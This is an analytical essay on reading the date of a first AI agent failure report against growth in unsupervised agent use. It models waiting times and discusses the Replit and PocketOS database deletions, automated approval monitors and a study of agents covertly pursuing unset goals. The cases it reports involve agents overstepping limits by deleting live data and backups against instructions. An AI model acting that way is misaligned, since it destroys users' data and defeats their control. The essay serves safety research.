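# Reading the first report of an AI agent failure in light of how much agents were used

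## What a first-report date records

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or deleting a file, and other software carries them out. Agents sometimes take actions that nobody asked for. A model's tendency to take a given kind of unwanted action when the situation allows it may be older than the first report of such a failure, though people often read the report's date as the date the tendency appeared. If the tendency is older but rare, the first report came only after agents had taken enough actions, without a person approving each one, for the failure to happen and for someone to notice it.

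In a well-documented case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin publicly reported the deletion in a July 18 post on X that SFist (2025) reproduced. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and no attacker was involved.

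### From chat window to agent

In a chat window, a language model produces text, and nothing further happens until the reader acts on it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that lets an agent act without waiting for the reader. The model receives a list of tools, such as a file editor, a database connection, or a shell that can run any command. To use one, it emits a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and the operation. A program around the model, called the harness, executes the call and returns the result, and the model issues the next call. One session can include hundreds of these rounds.

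The harness can show a permission prompt between the call and its execution, which displays the command and waits for the user to approve or reject it. A user who must approve each consequential action this way is working under confirmation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor have looser defaults, which let the agent's built-in tools write anywhere in the user's project without asking.

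With auto-approve, which users have nicknamed "YOLO mode", actions run without a prompt. People switch it on because the prompts are tiresome and users accept most of them anyway (93%, according to Anthropic). Anthropic also offers an intermediate setting, auto mode, in which a second model checks the riskier actions and blocks some of them. An unsupervised action is one that an agent carries out without a person approving that action beforehand, so an action that passes this automated check still counts as unsupervised.

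The Replit agent was working unsupervised in this sense. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public disclosures about agents, records that the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each. The code freeze was an instruction in words, and evidently nothing in the software enforced it.

### Five dates behind one post

Lemkin's post establishes one date. Four others underlie it, and they are much harder to find for this kind of failure, in which an agent deletes a live database against instructions.

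| Date | What happens on it | What the Replit case fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | A model version with the tendency comes into existence | July 18, 2025 at the latest |
| First occurrence | An agent somewhere first takes an action of this kind | July 18, 2025 at the latest |
| First detection | Someone first notices such an action | July 18, 2025 at the latest |
| First internal report | Someone first tells the company behind the agent or the model | Nothing certain before the public post |
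| First public report | Someone first tells the public | July 18, 2025 at the latest |

Each entry gives only the latest date by which the failure must have started. The post puts no upper bound on the latency, which is the time from the failure's onset to its first report.

A single dramatic failure is reported quickly once it happens. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, is dated July 19, one day after Lemkin's post. A similar deletion hit PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The firm's founder wrote about it publicly the next day. If such failures have a long latency, the delay must come earlier, either before the first occurrence or during earlier occurrences that nobody noticed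 or reported.

Some failures go unnoticed. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the cases where they could tell what the user knew, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which were typically silent leaks of credentials. The true share of unnoticed failures is presumably higher, because public reports leave out failures that nobody reported.

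Some failures are at first known only inside a company. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes an agent that deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic has since published these examples, but its staff knew of them first. On Replit's forum, in a thread titled *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a user complained that the agent had deleted a customer's database twice and that a support ticket had been open for 24 hours. Another user replied that something similar had happened to them once before. Complaints like these can sit in a support queue without ever entering a catalogue, so anyone who identifies a "first report" has to say whether they mean the first inside a company or the first in public.

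Anyone giving a first-report date also has to specify how broadly they define the kind of failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a public account from 2024 of an agent that had remote access to a user's machine and changed the system until the computer no longer worked. If the failure is defined as "an agent damages a system in a way its user did not intend", the first public report dates from 2024 or earlier. The reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered go back to February 2024, but they include demonstrated attacks and weaknesses as well as confirmed harm, so the earliest may not involve a deletion.

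Even the dates on record need checking. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source they could open for each. They corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model name. Any argument about when a type of failure began depends on the dates and model names. Two more records conflicted with their sources. In one, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

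### The argument in four steps

The case for reading a first report in light of use runs as follows.

1. The base rate (p), the probability that one unit of exposure produces the failure, is low.
2. Exposure, the accumulated number of unsupervised actions in which the failure could have occurred, was small at first and then grew fast.
3. The report probability (q), the probability that someone notices, recognises and reports a failure once it has occurred, did not fall enough to offset that growth.
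4. Therefore a late first report is weak evidence of a late onset.

Suppose one action in a million goes wrong in the relevant way. Ten thousand actions then carry about a 1% chance of at least one failure, while ten million should produce about ten. This increase doesn't require any change in the model. The third premise is needed because a failure has to be reported as well as happen. If users had grown less attentive as fast as they ran more agents, the growth in use would not have made a report any more likely, and so could not explain its timing.

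An observation favours one hypothesis over another to the degree that it is more probable under the first. If the tendency did not exist during those first ten thousand actions, there would certainly have been no reports of it, but even if it had existed all along, the chance of no reports would still have been about 99%, so their absence barely changes the odds. Having no reports through ten million actions would be much stronger evidence that the tendency was absent, provided that somebody would have reported a failure. The waiting-time formula covers the cases in between.

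The meaning of "rare" in premise 1 depends on what one counts. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident offline as a software project whose tests share the live database, so an agent that runs the tests to check a bug fix wipes 1,206 records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. No records disappeared in 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. Across all 108 of the team's replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

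So the tendency is common once the hazard is in place, but ordinary actions seem to run into such a hazard rarely. Counting every action by an agent that can delete gives a low base rate and a large exposure. Counting only sessions with tests wired to live data gives a high base rate and a small exposure, and premise 1 as stated is then false of the Replit case. The conclusion holds under either count, since the expected number of failures is the base rate times the exposure, and early on that product was small. But under the first count the expected number rises because of growth in use generally, while under the second it rises because of growth in risky set-ups, which matters for the rival readings below.

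There is less evidence from everyday use. To test auto mode, Anthropic assembled only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what its user wanted, taken from employees' sessions. Anthropic says the number is small because a model has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. The small number fits a low base rate and a low report probability equally well, and Anthropic does not say how many actions the 52 cases came from.

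This conclusion only removes a reason to think that a tendency is new. A claim that the tendency began earlier needs separate evidence, such as an earlier model doing the same thing under the same conditions.

A long latency does not make the failure less serious either. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, and that some of the firm's customers could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car. A low failure rate per action did not reduce the harm to those customers. If anything, an old tendency is harder to fix than a new one, because going back to the previous model would not remove it.

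### Rival readings and what each predicts

Among the agent failure incidents that Wang and colleagues judged suitable for replication, those without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Every explanation discussed here would produce such a rise. Kumar and colleagues note that media attention, regulation, product adoption and researchers' tools all change over time, and they decline to infer any failure rate from the counts in their catalogue. If growing exposure is the explanation, failures per action should stay roughly flat for a given kind of task while reports climb along with use. Three other explanations predict something different.

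One possible explanation for a late first report is that a new model introduced the tendency to fail. Failures per action should then jump at a particular release, and earlier models should behave well when given the same task with the same access. Ezell and colleagues would class this under system factors, which include the model's training, the developer's standing instructions and the code around the model. An update to that code could therefore produce the same jump without a new model. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists the Replit deletion alongside an assistant called OpenClaw that purged a user's emails and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that deleted a user's home directory. No single faulty release explains all three, though several developers could each have introduced the problem separately. Wang and colleagues gave older or weaker models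 some of the incidents that their five current models had not repeated, and those models reproduced 23 of them unchanged. The tendency toward these failures seems to have shrunk in newer models, which counts against a late onset, although the weaker models were not necessarily in use before the first report.

The tasks may also have changed. People may have begun to hand agents live databases, broad credentials and longer jobs, where earlier they had asked for snippets of code. If so, failures should cluster in the new kinds of work, and old models should fail there too. The near-absence of harm in the controls that Wang and colleagues ran shows how much the surroundings can matter. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent at PocketOS used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but carried broad rights, and the cloud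 provider's system erased the data without asking for confirmation. This reading overlaps with the exposure reading when exposure means hazardous set-ups only. The two differ if the number of risky jobs grew much faster than the number of actions.

The date may instead record when people began to look for failures. In that case, older failures should be reported after a famous one, smaller harms should start to be reported, and reports should grow faster than use even though failures per action have not changed. There are signs of the first effect. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the PocketOS founder's post gathered accounts of other people's losses, including a dissertation that disappeared while an agent was looking for duplicate articles.

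In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) offer a rough check on how much of the rise in reports attention can explain. They searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their users had not set, or behaving in related ways, and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject grew 1.7-fold. If the volume of discussion is a fair gauge of attention, attention alone did not drive the increase. The comparison cannot separate the remaining explanations, because they did not divide the incidents by the amount of use. Scheming is also a different kind of failure from a careless deletion.

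Most of the predictions concern failures per action, by model and type of task. To calculate these rates, an investigator needs logs of what agents did, including sessions in which nothing went wrong. Ezell and colleagues note that incident databases rely largely on public information and usually lack logs even of the failures.

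## How long a rare failure waits for its first report

Even without logs of uneventful sessions, we can estimate how long the first report of a failure should take, given how rare the failure is and how much people use agents. We can then judge whether a wait of a year is surprising for a tendency that existed all along. The calculation needs the base rate p, the report probability q, and the exposure E(t), which accumulates over the time t since onset.

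### The formula

The probability that an unsupervised action leads to a reported failure is p times q, or pq, so the probability that it does not is 1 − pq. If the actions are independent of one another, the probability that n of them in a row lead to none is (1 − pq)ⁿ. When pq is tiny, this is almost exactly exp(−pqn), where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Putting the exposure in place of n gives the waiting-time formula:

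chance of no report by time t = exp(−p q E(t))

The average exposure before the first report is 1/(pq). Setting the formula equal to one half gives the median, 0.69/(pq), which is the exposure by which half of all such failures would have had a report. The average is larger because a few very long waits pull it up.

Reliability engineers use the same formula for faults in ordinary programs. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield give the chance that a fault causing failures at a rate λ survives a usage time t as exp(−λt). When engineers need to see d failures before they can identify the fault, the simple version of the theory replaces λ with λ/d. Here the report probability q takes the place of 1/d, so a q of 0.05 corresponds to a d of 20.

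Suppose, for example, that p is 1 in 10 million, q is 0.05, and agents start out taking 10 million unsupervised actions a month. These numbers are invented. Then pq is 1 in 200 million, so the average exposure before the first report is 200 million actions and the median is 139 million. At that initial rate, agents cause about one failure a month, and people report one failure in twenty.

The first reported failure is then, on average, the twentieth to occur, and the chance that it is also the first to occur is 5%. Both figures depend only on q, so they hold however fast use grows. In this example, someone who takes the first report for the first occurrence would usually be wrong and would miss most of the harm done by then.

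### Steady use and growing use

If use stays flat at 10 million actions a month, the median wait for a first report is 13.9 months, when exposure reaches 139 million actions. The average wait is 20 months. There is a 5% chance of a report within the first month and a 5% chance of none after 60 months, so even if every input were known exactly, the first report could plausibly come anywhere from one month to five years after onset.

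Now let use double every three months. The monthly pace at time t is 10 million × 2^(t/3), and adding up the actions from onset to time t gives

E(t) = 43.3 million × (2^(t/3) − 1)

The 43.3 million is the starting pace divided by the monthly growth rate, which is ln 2 / 3, or 0.231. Exposure reaches the median of 139 million actions when 2^(t/3) is 4.2, after 6.2 months. The chance of a report reaches 5% at 10.3 million actions, after 0.9 months, and 95% at 599 million actions, after 11.7 months. Growth cuts the wait for a 95% chance from about five years to about one, but hardly changes the wait for a 5% chance.

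This result depends on q staying constant. If q halved every three months while use doubled, the expected number of reports would stay at 0.05 a month and the median wait would go back to 13.9 months.

Fast growth also makes the date of the first report a weaker guide to when the tendency began. Suppose the tendency had existed for many years before month 0, with use doubling every three months throughout. Agents would have carried out 43.3 million actions before month 0, the same number as in the three months after it. The median date of the first report would move from month 6.2 to month 5.0. If the tendency had instead begun six months after month 0, the median would be month 8.5. The 5 to 95% range is almost 11 months wide, so neither shift is large enough to infer from a single date. A first report in month 7, for example, fits a tendency that is years old about as well as one that appeared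 in month 0.

### Why failures of different rarity surface together

When use is constant, a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to surface, but when use grows exponentially, it takes only a few more doublings of use. The table applies the formula to four base rates, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Base rate (p) | Median wait, flat use | Median wait, use doubling every 3 months |
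|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 13.9 months | 6.2 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 11.6 years | 15.1 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 116 years | 25.0 months |

A failure ten times rarer than the one in the running example surfaces about 9 months later. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds close to 10 months, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings of three months each. The first step is shorter because exposure starts from zero and at first grows proportionally faster than monthly use.

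If two unrelated failures have both been possible since month 0, one with a base rate of 1 in 10 million and the other 1 in 100 million, the chance that their first reports come within a year of each other is 9% under flat use and 72% if use doubles every three months. A reader who saw both reports in the same year might look for a common cause, such as a recent model release, even though the two failures share only the growth in use.

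The two tendencies do not need to have started together, either. If the rarer one had existed for years before month 0, its median first report would come only about four days sooner, because almost all the exposure that matters for so rare a failure comes late. The rarer failure has a one in eleven chance of being reported first, whether use is flat or growing, because both failures arise from the same stream of actions.

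This holds only while use keeps growing. If use levelled off after a year, at 160 million actions a month, the median wait for the first report of the 1-in-100-million failure would be 16.6 months, not much longer than with continued growth. For the 1-in-1-billion failure, it would be almost eight years. Beyond that, a failure ten times rarer would again take roughly ten times as long to be reported.

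Failure rates in ordinary software do vary this widely. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) summarises data that E. N. Adams gathered over many years and published in an IBM journal in 1984. In stable, released IBM products, the average time between failures caused by a single error ranged from 18 months to more than 5,000 years, and for more than half of the errors it was over 1,500 years. Mills and colleagues add that the variation was extremely high in every major IBM software product.

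No machine has run for 5,000 years, so engineers can learn of such an error only by pooling the experience of many installations. By the waiting-time formula, one continuously running machine has a 0.2% chance of meeting the 5,000-year error within ten years, while 5,000 machines would meet it about once a year. An error of the 18-month kind would almost certainly appear on the single machine within the same ten years. If an error was in the code when the product shipped, its onset is the shipping date, however long customers take to run into it. The IBM data are therefore easier to interpret than any agent failure, whose onset is unknown.

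The rarest and most common errors in that range differ in frequency by a factor of about 3,300. If use doubled every three months, their median times to first failure would be less than three years apart.

Mills and colleagues concluded that counting errors per thousand lines of code was a poor guide to reliability, because engineers could remove more than 60% of the errors and reduce the failure rate by less than 3%. The same figures also imply that most of the distinct ways a product could fail had not yet been found and contributed almost nothing to the failures customers were having. As the number of customers grew, they would keep finding new kinds of failure in unchanged code.

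First reports of new kinds of failure can arrive at a constant rate even when agents have developed no new tendencies. Bishop and Bloomfield work out the case in which faults are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many near a failure rate of one in a million as near one in a billion. In their theory, engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, so every failure is of a new kind. Each tenfold increase in total use then brings the same number of new kinds. If agents are used at a constant rate, going from 10 months of use to 100 takes 90 months, and the next tenfold increase takes 900. If total use doubles every three months, each tenfold increase takes about 10 months, so first reports arrive at a constant rate.

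The IBM figures do not establish that the tendencies of language models are spread the same way. An error in conventional code is at a fixed place, and Mills and colleagues point out that repeating the same starting conditions and history of use reproduces the same failure. A language model, by contrast, can act differently on two identical requests. But the formula needs only a small, stable probability of failure per action. The probabilities in Adams's data also came from use, since customers ran the same code through different histories and few of those histories reached the error.

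### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that actions are independent and that p is the same for each one. Neither assumption is quite true of agents, and the two errors affect the wait differently.

**Actions come in sessions.** Grouping them does not by itself change the expected number of reports. If a session has 200 actions and at most one goes wrong, each session has a 1-in-50,000 chance of a failure, and the wait is the same as before. The wait gets longer when failures arrive in bursts, for instance when an agent misreads an instruction and then deletes one file after another. If each bad session contains five failures, there are a fifth as many bad sessions for the same p. Suppose the user either notices the whole burst or misses it, with a 5% chance of a report for the session. The median wait under growth then rises from 6.2 to 12.3 months. If each of the five failures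 instead has its own independent 5% chance of a report, the session has a 23% chance, and the median is 6.5 months. The first case seems more realistic, since a person who checks a session at all will probably see more than one of the missing files.

**Rates differ between situations.** If 1 action in 100 takes place in a hazardous set-up with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, and the rest are harmless, the average failure probability is still 1 in 10 million and the formula gives the same waits. The formula fails when the mix changes. If the hazardous share doubled every six months, hazardous actions would double every two months, and the median wait would fall from 6.2 to 5.1 months.

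The effect is much larger when users suddenly take up a new kind of work. Suppose nobody gives agents access to live databases until month 12, when use has reached 160 million actions a month, and from then on 1 action in 100 is of the hazardous kind. The median wait from that moment is 0.8 months, even though the tendency may be years old. Bishop and Bloomfield discuss the equivalent for ordinary software. They expect a short-term peak in failures when users enter a new mode of use, because the faults in that mode have had effectively no usage time, however long the program has run in other modes. In their analysis, these peaks matter less once users have covered all the modes for long enough.

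Such changes of use do happen after release. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, studied triggers, the conditions that turn a dormant fault into a failure, in a large operating system during its first two years with customers. They found that the distribution of triggers changed over that time. Treating p as constant is therefore an approximation, even when the code hasn't changed.

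Nobody knows p, and uncertainty about its average remains even though differences between actions average out. Bishop and Bloomfield describe the spread of fault rates with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that includes the exponential distribution. If pq is equally uncertain here, with an exponential distribution around the same mean of 1 in 200 million, the chance of no report becomes 1/(1 + E/200 million). That chance falls much more slowly at large exposures, because a long period without a report suggests that pq is low. The median under growth rises only from 6.2 to 7.5 months, but the top of the 5 to 95% range rises from 11.7 to 19.4 months. This wider range better reflects the uncertainty about a real agent, though an exponential distribution may still be too narrow when estimates of a rare failure can be out by a factor of a hundred.

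**Some failures happen only in long runs.** For example, an agent might lose track of an early instruction only after many steps. Such a failure can occur only during actions late in long runs, and the number of these actions grows much faster than total use as runs get longer. Suppose the failure can happen only after the 200th action of a run, and each action has the same chance of ending the run. When runs average 20 actions, about 1 action in 28,500 comes after the 200th. At an average of 40 it is about 1 in 158, and at 80 it is about 1 in 12.

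Suppose the base rate is 1 in a million for those late actions, total use grows at the same rate, and a product update in month 12 raises the average run from 20 actions to 80. The chance of any report before the update is 0.11%. After it, the median wait is about one month. The timing would look like strong evidence that the update had given the model a new tendency to fail, although the probability of failure in a late action never changed. The update still made the failure far more frequent in practice, and a customer who lost data would have good reason to blame it.

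A change in agents' situations or run lengths can therefore produce a first report as suddenly as a new tendency would, even if the tendency to fail is not new. Growth in total use produces first reports more gradually, spreading them over most of a year even for equally rare failures.

### The same problem with introduced species

Ecologists usually know when a foreign plant or animal was first recorded in a region, but they have to guess when it arrived, which may have been years earlier. In *On the pattern of discovery of introduced species*, Costello and Solow (2003) argue that discoveries can rise with no increase in either introductions or sampling, because discoveries also depend on how a species' population grows after it arrives. They dispute the common claim that species are arriving in the United States at an increasing rate, which is based partly on the rise in discoveries.

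Population growth is the part of their argument most similar to agent adoption. A handful of newly arrived mussels is easy to miss, as is a failure that happens once a month among a few thousand users. Both become easier to find as the mussels or users multiply, even if nobody searches harder.

*Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation* describes Solow and Costello's statistical model of how species arrivals turn into records. The expected number of first records in a given year is a sum over that year and all earlier ones. Each year in the sum contributes the number of species that arrived in it, multiplied by the probability that a species arriving then is first found in the given year.

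In an invented example, ten species arrive every year, starting in year 1, and each undiscovered species has a 2% chance of being discovered per year. The expected number of discoveries is 0.2 in year 1, 1.8 in year 10 and 6.4 in year 50. The ninefold rise in the first decade comes entirely from the growing stock of undiscovered species. If the chance of discovery stays constant, discoveries eventually level off at ten a year, because people cannot keep finding species faster than they arrive.

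Discoveries can outnumber arrivals for a while if the chance of discovery goes up. By the end of year 50, about 312 species are present and unrecorded. If the yearly chance then rises from 2% to 10%, the expected number of finds jumps from 6.4 to 32 in a year, more than three times the rate of arrival. Rapid growth in the use of agents would have the same effect on unreported tendencies, since it raises the chance of a first report for all of them at once. Even if each new model brought the same number of new tendencies, first reports could rise steeply and outnumber the new tendencies for a time.

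Cohen and Carlton, in a 1995 report for two US agencies, counted 212 introduced species in San Francisco Bay and its delta. They estimated an average of one new species every 36 weeks since 1850, and at least one every 24 weeks since 1970. The later figure is based on first collection records, so it measures how often people found a new species. Solow and Costello (2004), in *Estimating the Rate of Species Introductions from the Discovery Record*, explain that such a record can't be read directly as a record of introductions, because it depends on both when species arrive and when people discover them. Introductions to the bay may well have accelerated too, but showing that requires other evidence.

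One way to get such evidence is to look at native species. For its analysis of invasions, the globalisation study also compiled 512,736 first records of native insects and 541,139 of native plants, country by country, from 1750 to 2000. These species had been there all along, so a rise in their first records has to come from changes in how people looked for and recorded them. For agents, the closest equivalent would be a failure that investigators already know older models had.

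## Adoption curves and the count of unsupervised actions

The waiting times above are based on an invented pace of 10 million unsupervised actions a month, doubling every three months. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how people use their coding agents, but these are mostly growth rates and percentages, with no total for unsupervised actions. Once we decide what to count, we can still use them to see roughly how exposure has changed.

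### What to count

A unit of exposure is good if doubling the number of units, with everything else unchanged, doubles the expected number of failures. The right unit depends on the failure.

| Unit | Failure it suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A set-up mistake, such as giving the agent an administrator's password | Someone who tries the agent once counts as much as someone who runs it all day |
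| Sessions | A hazard present from the start, such as tests wired to a live database | One session may contain three actions and another three thousand |
| Hours of uninterrupted running | Losing track of an early instruction late in a long run | A faster model does more in an hour |
| Tool calls | Proposing a harmful action, whether or not anyone stops it | Many calls only read a file |
| Unapproved tool calls | A deletion that a user could have refused | Most of these calls could do no harm |
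| Irreversible actions | Lasting loss, such as an email sent to the wrong customer | The same command may be reversible on one system and not on another |

The Replit deletion should be measured against the number of unapproved tool calls, and its rebuilt version, in which running the tests wipes the records, against the number of sessions. The choice of count matters most when the mix of activity changes, because the total number of tool calls then grows at a different rate from the number of dangerous ones.

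### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets. The first contains whole sessions from Claude Code, but this is a single product used mainly for programming. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other firms use to build their own agents on its models. These calls came from a wide range of customers, but the researchers could not link them into sessions. A Claude model read each sampled call in its context and estimated how risky it was and whether a person was involved.

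In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust building gradually, and adds that some users may have been changing a default they disliked. There may also be a selection effect. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

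Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Interrupting is a form of supervision, but it comes after the agent has started to act. It can stop a long refactoring that has gone wrong, but it would probably not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

The study also timed turns. A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months studied. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

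That rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if better models had been the only cause, each release should have produced a jump. This matters for working out when a tendency began, because a failure that needs a long run could have surfaced during those months without a new model causing it.

From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the newcomers changed the mix of sessions and that other users returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The number of long turns can grow even when the percentile falls. If the total number of turns doubled while the share lasting over 45 minutes fell from 0.10% to 0.07%, the number of turns over 45 minutes would still rise by 40%.

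In the API sample, 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Manual checks showed that the model sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the human-involvement shares as upper bounds. If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in the rest, at least 2 calls in 1,000 were irreversible with nobody involved. The real number could be lower, since users may watch irreversible actions more closely and some of the calls came from simulations or security tests.

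The 0.8% figure is based on judgements made from the text around each call, and that text may not show whether a backup exists. At PocketOS, the backups disappeared along with the database.

### Bypassed prompts and a new default

Users can avoid permission prompts in several ways, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports how common they are. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses all permission checks. About 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands.

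As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also created a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because it runs whatever code the agent gives it. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

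The 62% includes anyone who bypassed the prompts even once, so it overstates how much work went unsupervised. The 25% probably understates it, because a session that starts under confirmation may still have a rule that lets the agent run any Python code. The 25% also doesn't show a change since the February study, because that study measured full auto-approve and broke its figures down by users' experience, while the August figure covers all interactive sessions, grouped by starting mode.

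Anthropic then changed the default for people who never touch the settings. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced auto mode as a research preview on March 24, with confirmation still the default. Auto mode became available to all users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported that day. Users with a pinned default kept it, and Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in.

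In an update dated October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Enterprise administrators would get notice before their organisations switched. This change probably affects many people who do not write software and whose agents handle documents or email.

Actions in auto mode count as unsupervised, so the change of default on August 14 raised the share of unsupervised actions. Suppose a group of newcomers would have auto-approved a fifth of their actions under the old default. Under the new one, nearly all their actions are unsupervised, which is about five times as many. The automated check should make each of those actions less likely to do harm, but expected failures of a kind the check doesn't recognise would also rise about fivefold. A first report in the autumn of 2026 could therefore be due more to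 the change of default than to any model released around that time.

### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's figures show faster growth than the rate assumed in the worked example. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly active users of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. That is a doubling about every two months.

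People also gave agents bigger jobs. In a small sample of individual accounts, 2.1% of active users in December 2025 gave Codex at least one task that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. Daily running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% for organisational users and 50% for individual users. OpenAI's own staff used agents much more. On an average day, employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work, which is possible only because several agents work at once. The median employee ran 2.5 hours on the day measured.

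Johnston and colleagues warn that counts of users and messages may become less informative as agents spread, and suggest tracking running time, concurrency and task complexity. They do not break these measures down by permission setting, so their data show that agent activity grew but not how much of it was unsupervised.

OpenAI's Codex works by default in a sandbox, where it can edit the project and run local commands but cannot reach the network. It needs approval to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent decides on those requests in place of the user. In the paper's illustration, drawn from a snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under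 manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven, and only three of the denials led Codex to stop and ask a person.

The increase in unsupervised actions depends on which actions are counted. Among all tool calls, the switch to automated review raised unsupervised actions from 9,280 to 9,993, or 8%. Among actions outside the sandbox, where an agent could reach a live database over the network, it raised them from zero to 713. Failures inside the sandbox, such as an overwritten project file, were already unsupervised before the switch. The zero slightly understates the earlier number, since Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had already allowed every command beginning with the word "python". They also caution that the proportions depend on the task and the configuration. By April 2026, most Codex Desktop use within OpenAI, measured in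 tokens (the units of text a model processes), was under automated review.

### Users, actions and the unsupervised share

Exposure per month is the product of three numbers:

unsupervised actions = users × actions per user × unsupervised share

Growth in exposure is therefore the product of the growth in each. The middle term is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, gives some idea of its size. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average, which makes roughly 40 actions a session. Prompts from novices in the subject set off about five actions each, compared with about twelve for experts.

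About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. If the figure of ten actions per prompt is an ordinary mean across sessions, and the busiest sessions have as many prompts as the others, that 2% accounts for at least a fifth of all actions. A modest increase in the number of very heavy users could then add more exposure than a large increase in occasional users.

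An invented example shows how the terms interact. A product has 1,000 experienced users, each responsible for 2,000 agent actions a month, 40% of them unsupervised. Then 1,000 cautious newcomers join, each responsible for 1,000 actions a month, 20% of them unsupervised. Some months later, the newcomers behave like the experienced users.

| | Before | Newcomers arrive | Newcomers settle in |
|---|---|---|---|
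| Users | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Actions per user per month | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Unsupervised share | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| Unsupervised actions per month | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 |

When the newcomers arrive, the average user does less with the agent and supervises a larger share of what it does. Exposure still rises by 25%, because the newcomers add 200,000 unsupervised actions and the original users haven't changed their habits. An analyst who saw only the unsupervised share fall from 40% to 33% might conclude that people had become more careful and that a new failure must have some other cause.

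In the last column, exposure rises by another 60% with no new users. If real users supervise agents less as they gain experience, a surge of sign-ups keeps raising exposure for months after it ends, and a first report may come well after the growth that made it likely.

Anthropic's 20% and 40% are shares of sessions, but the formula for exposure uses shares of actions. If auto-approved sessions contain twice as many actions as the others, 20% of sessions means 33% of actions, and 40% means 57%. The study of 400,000 sessions also leaves out "headless" use, in which a script or another program often starts the agent and nobody may be present to approve its actions. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity.

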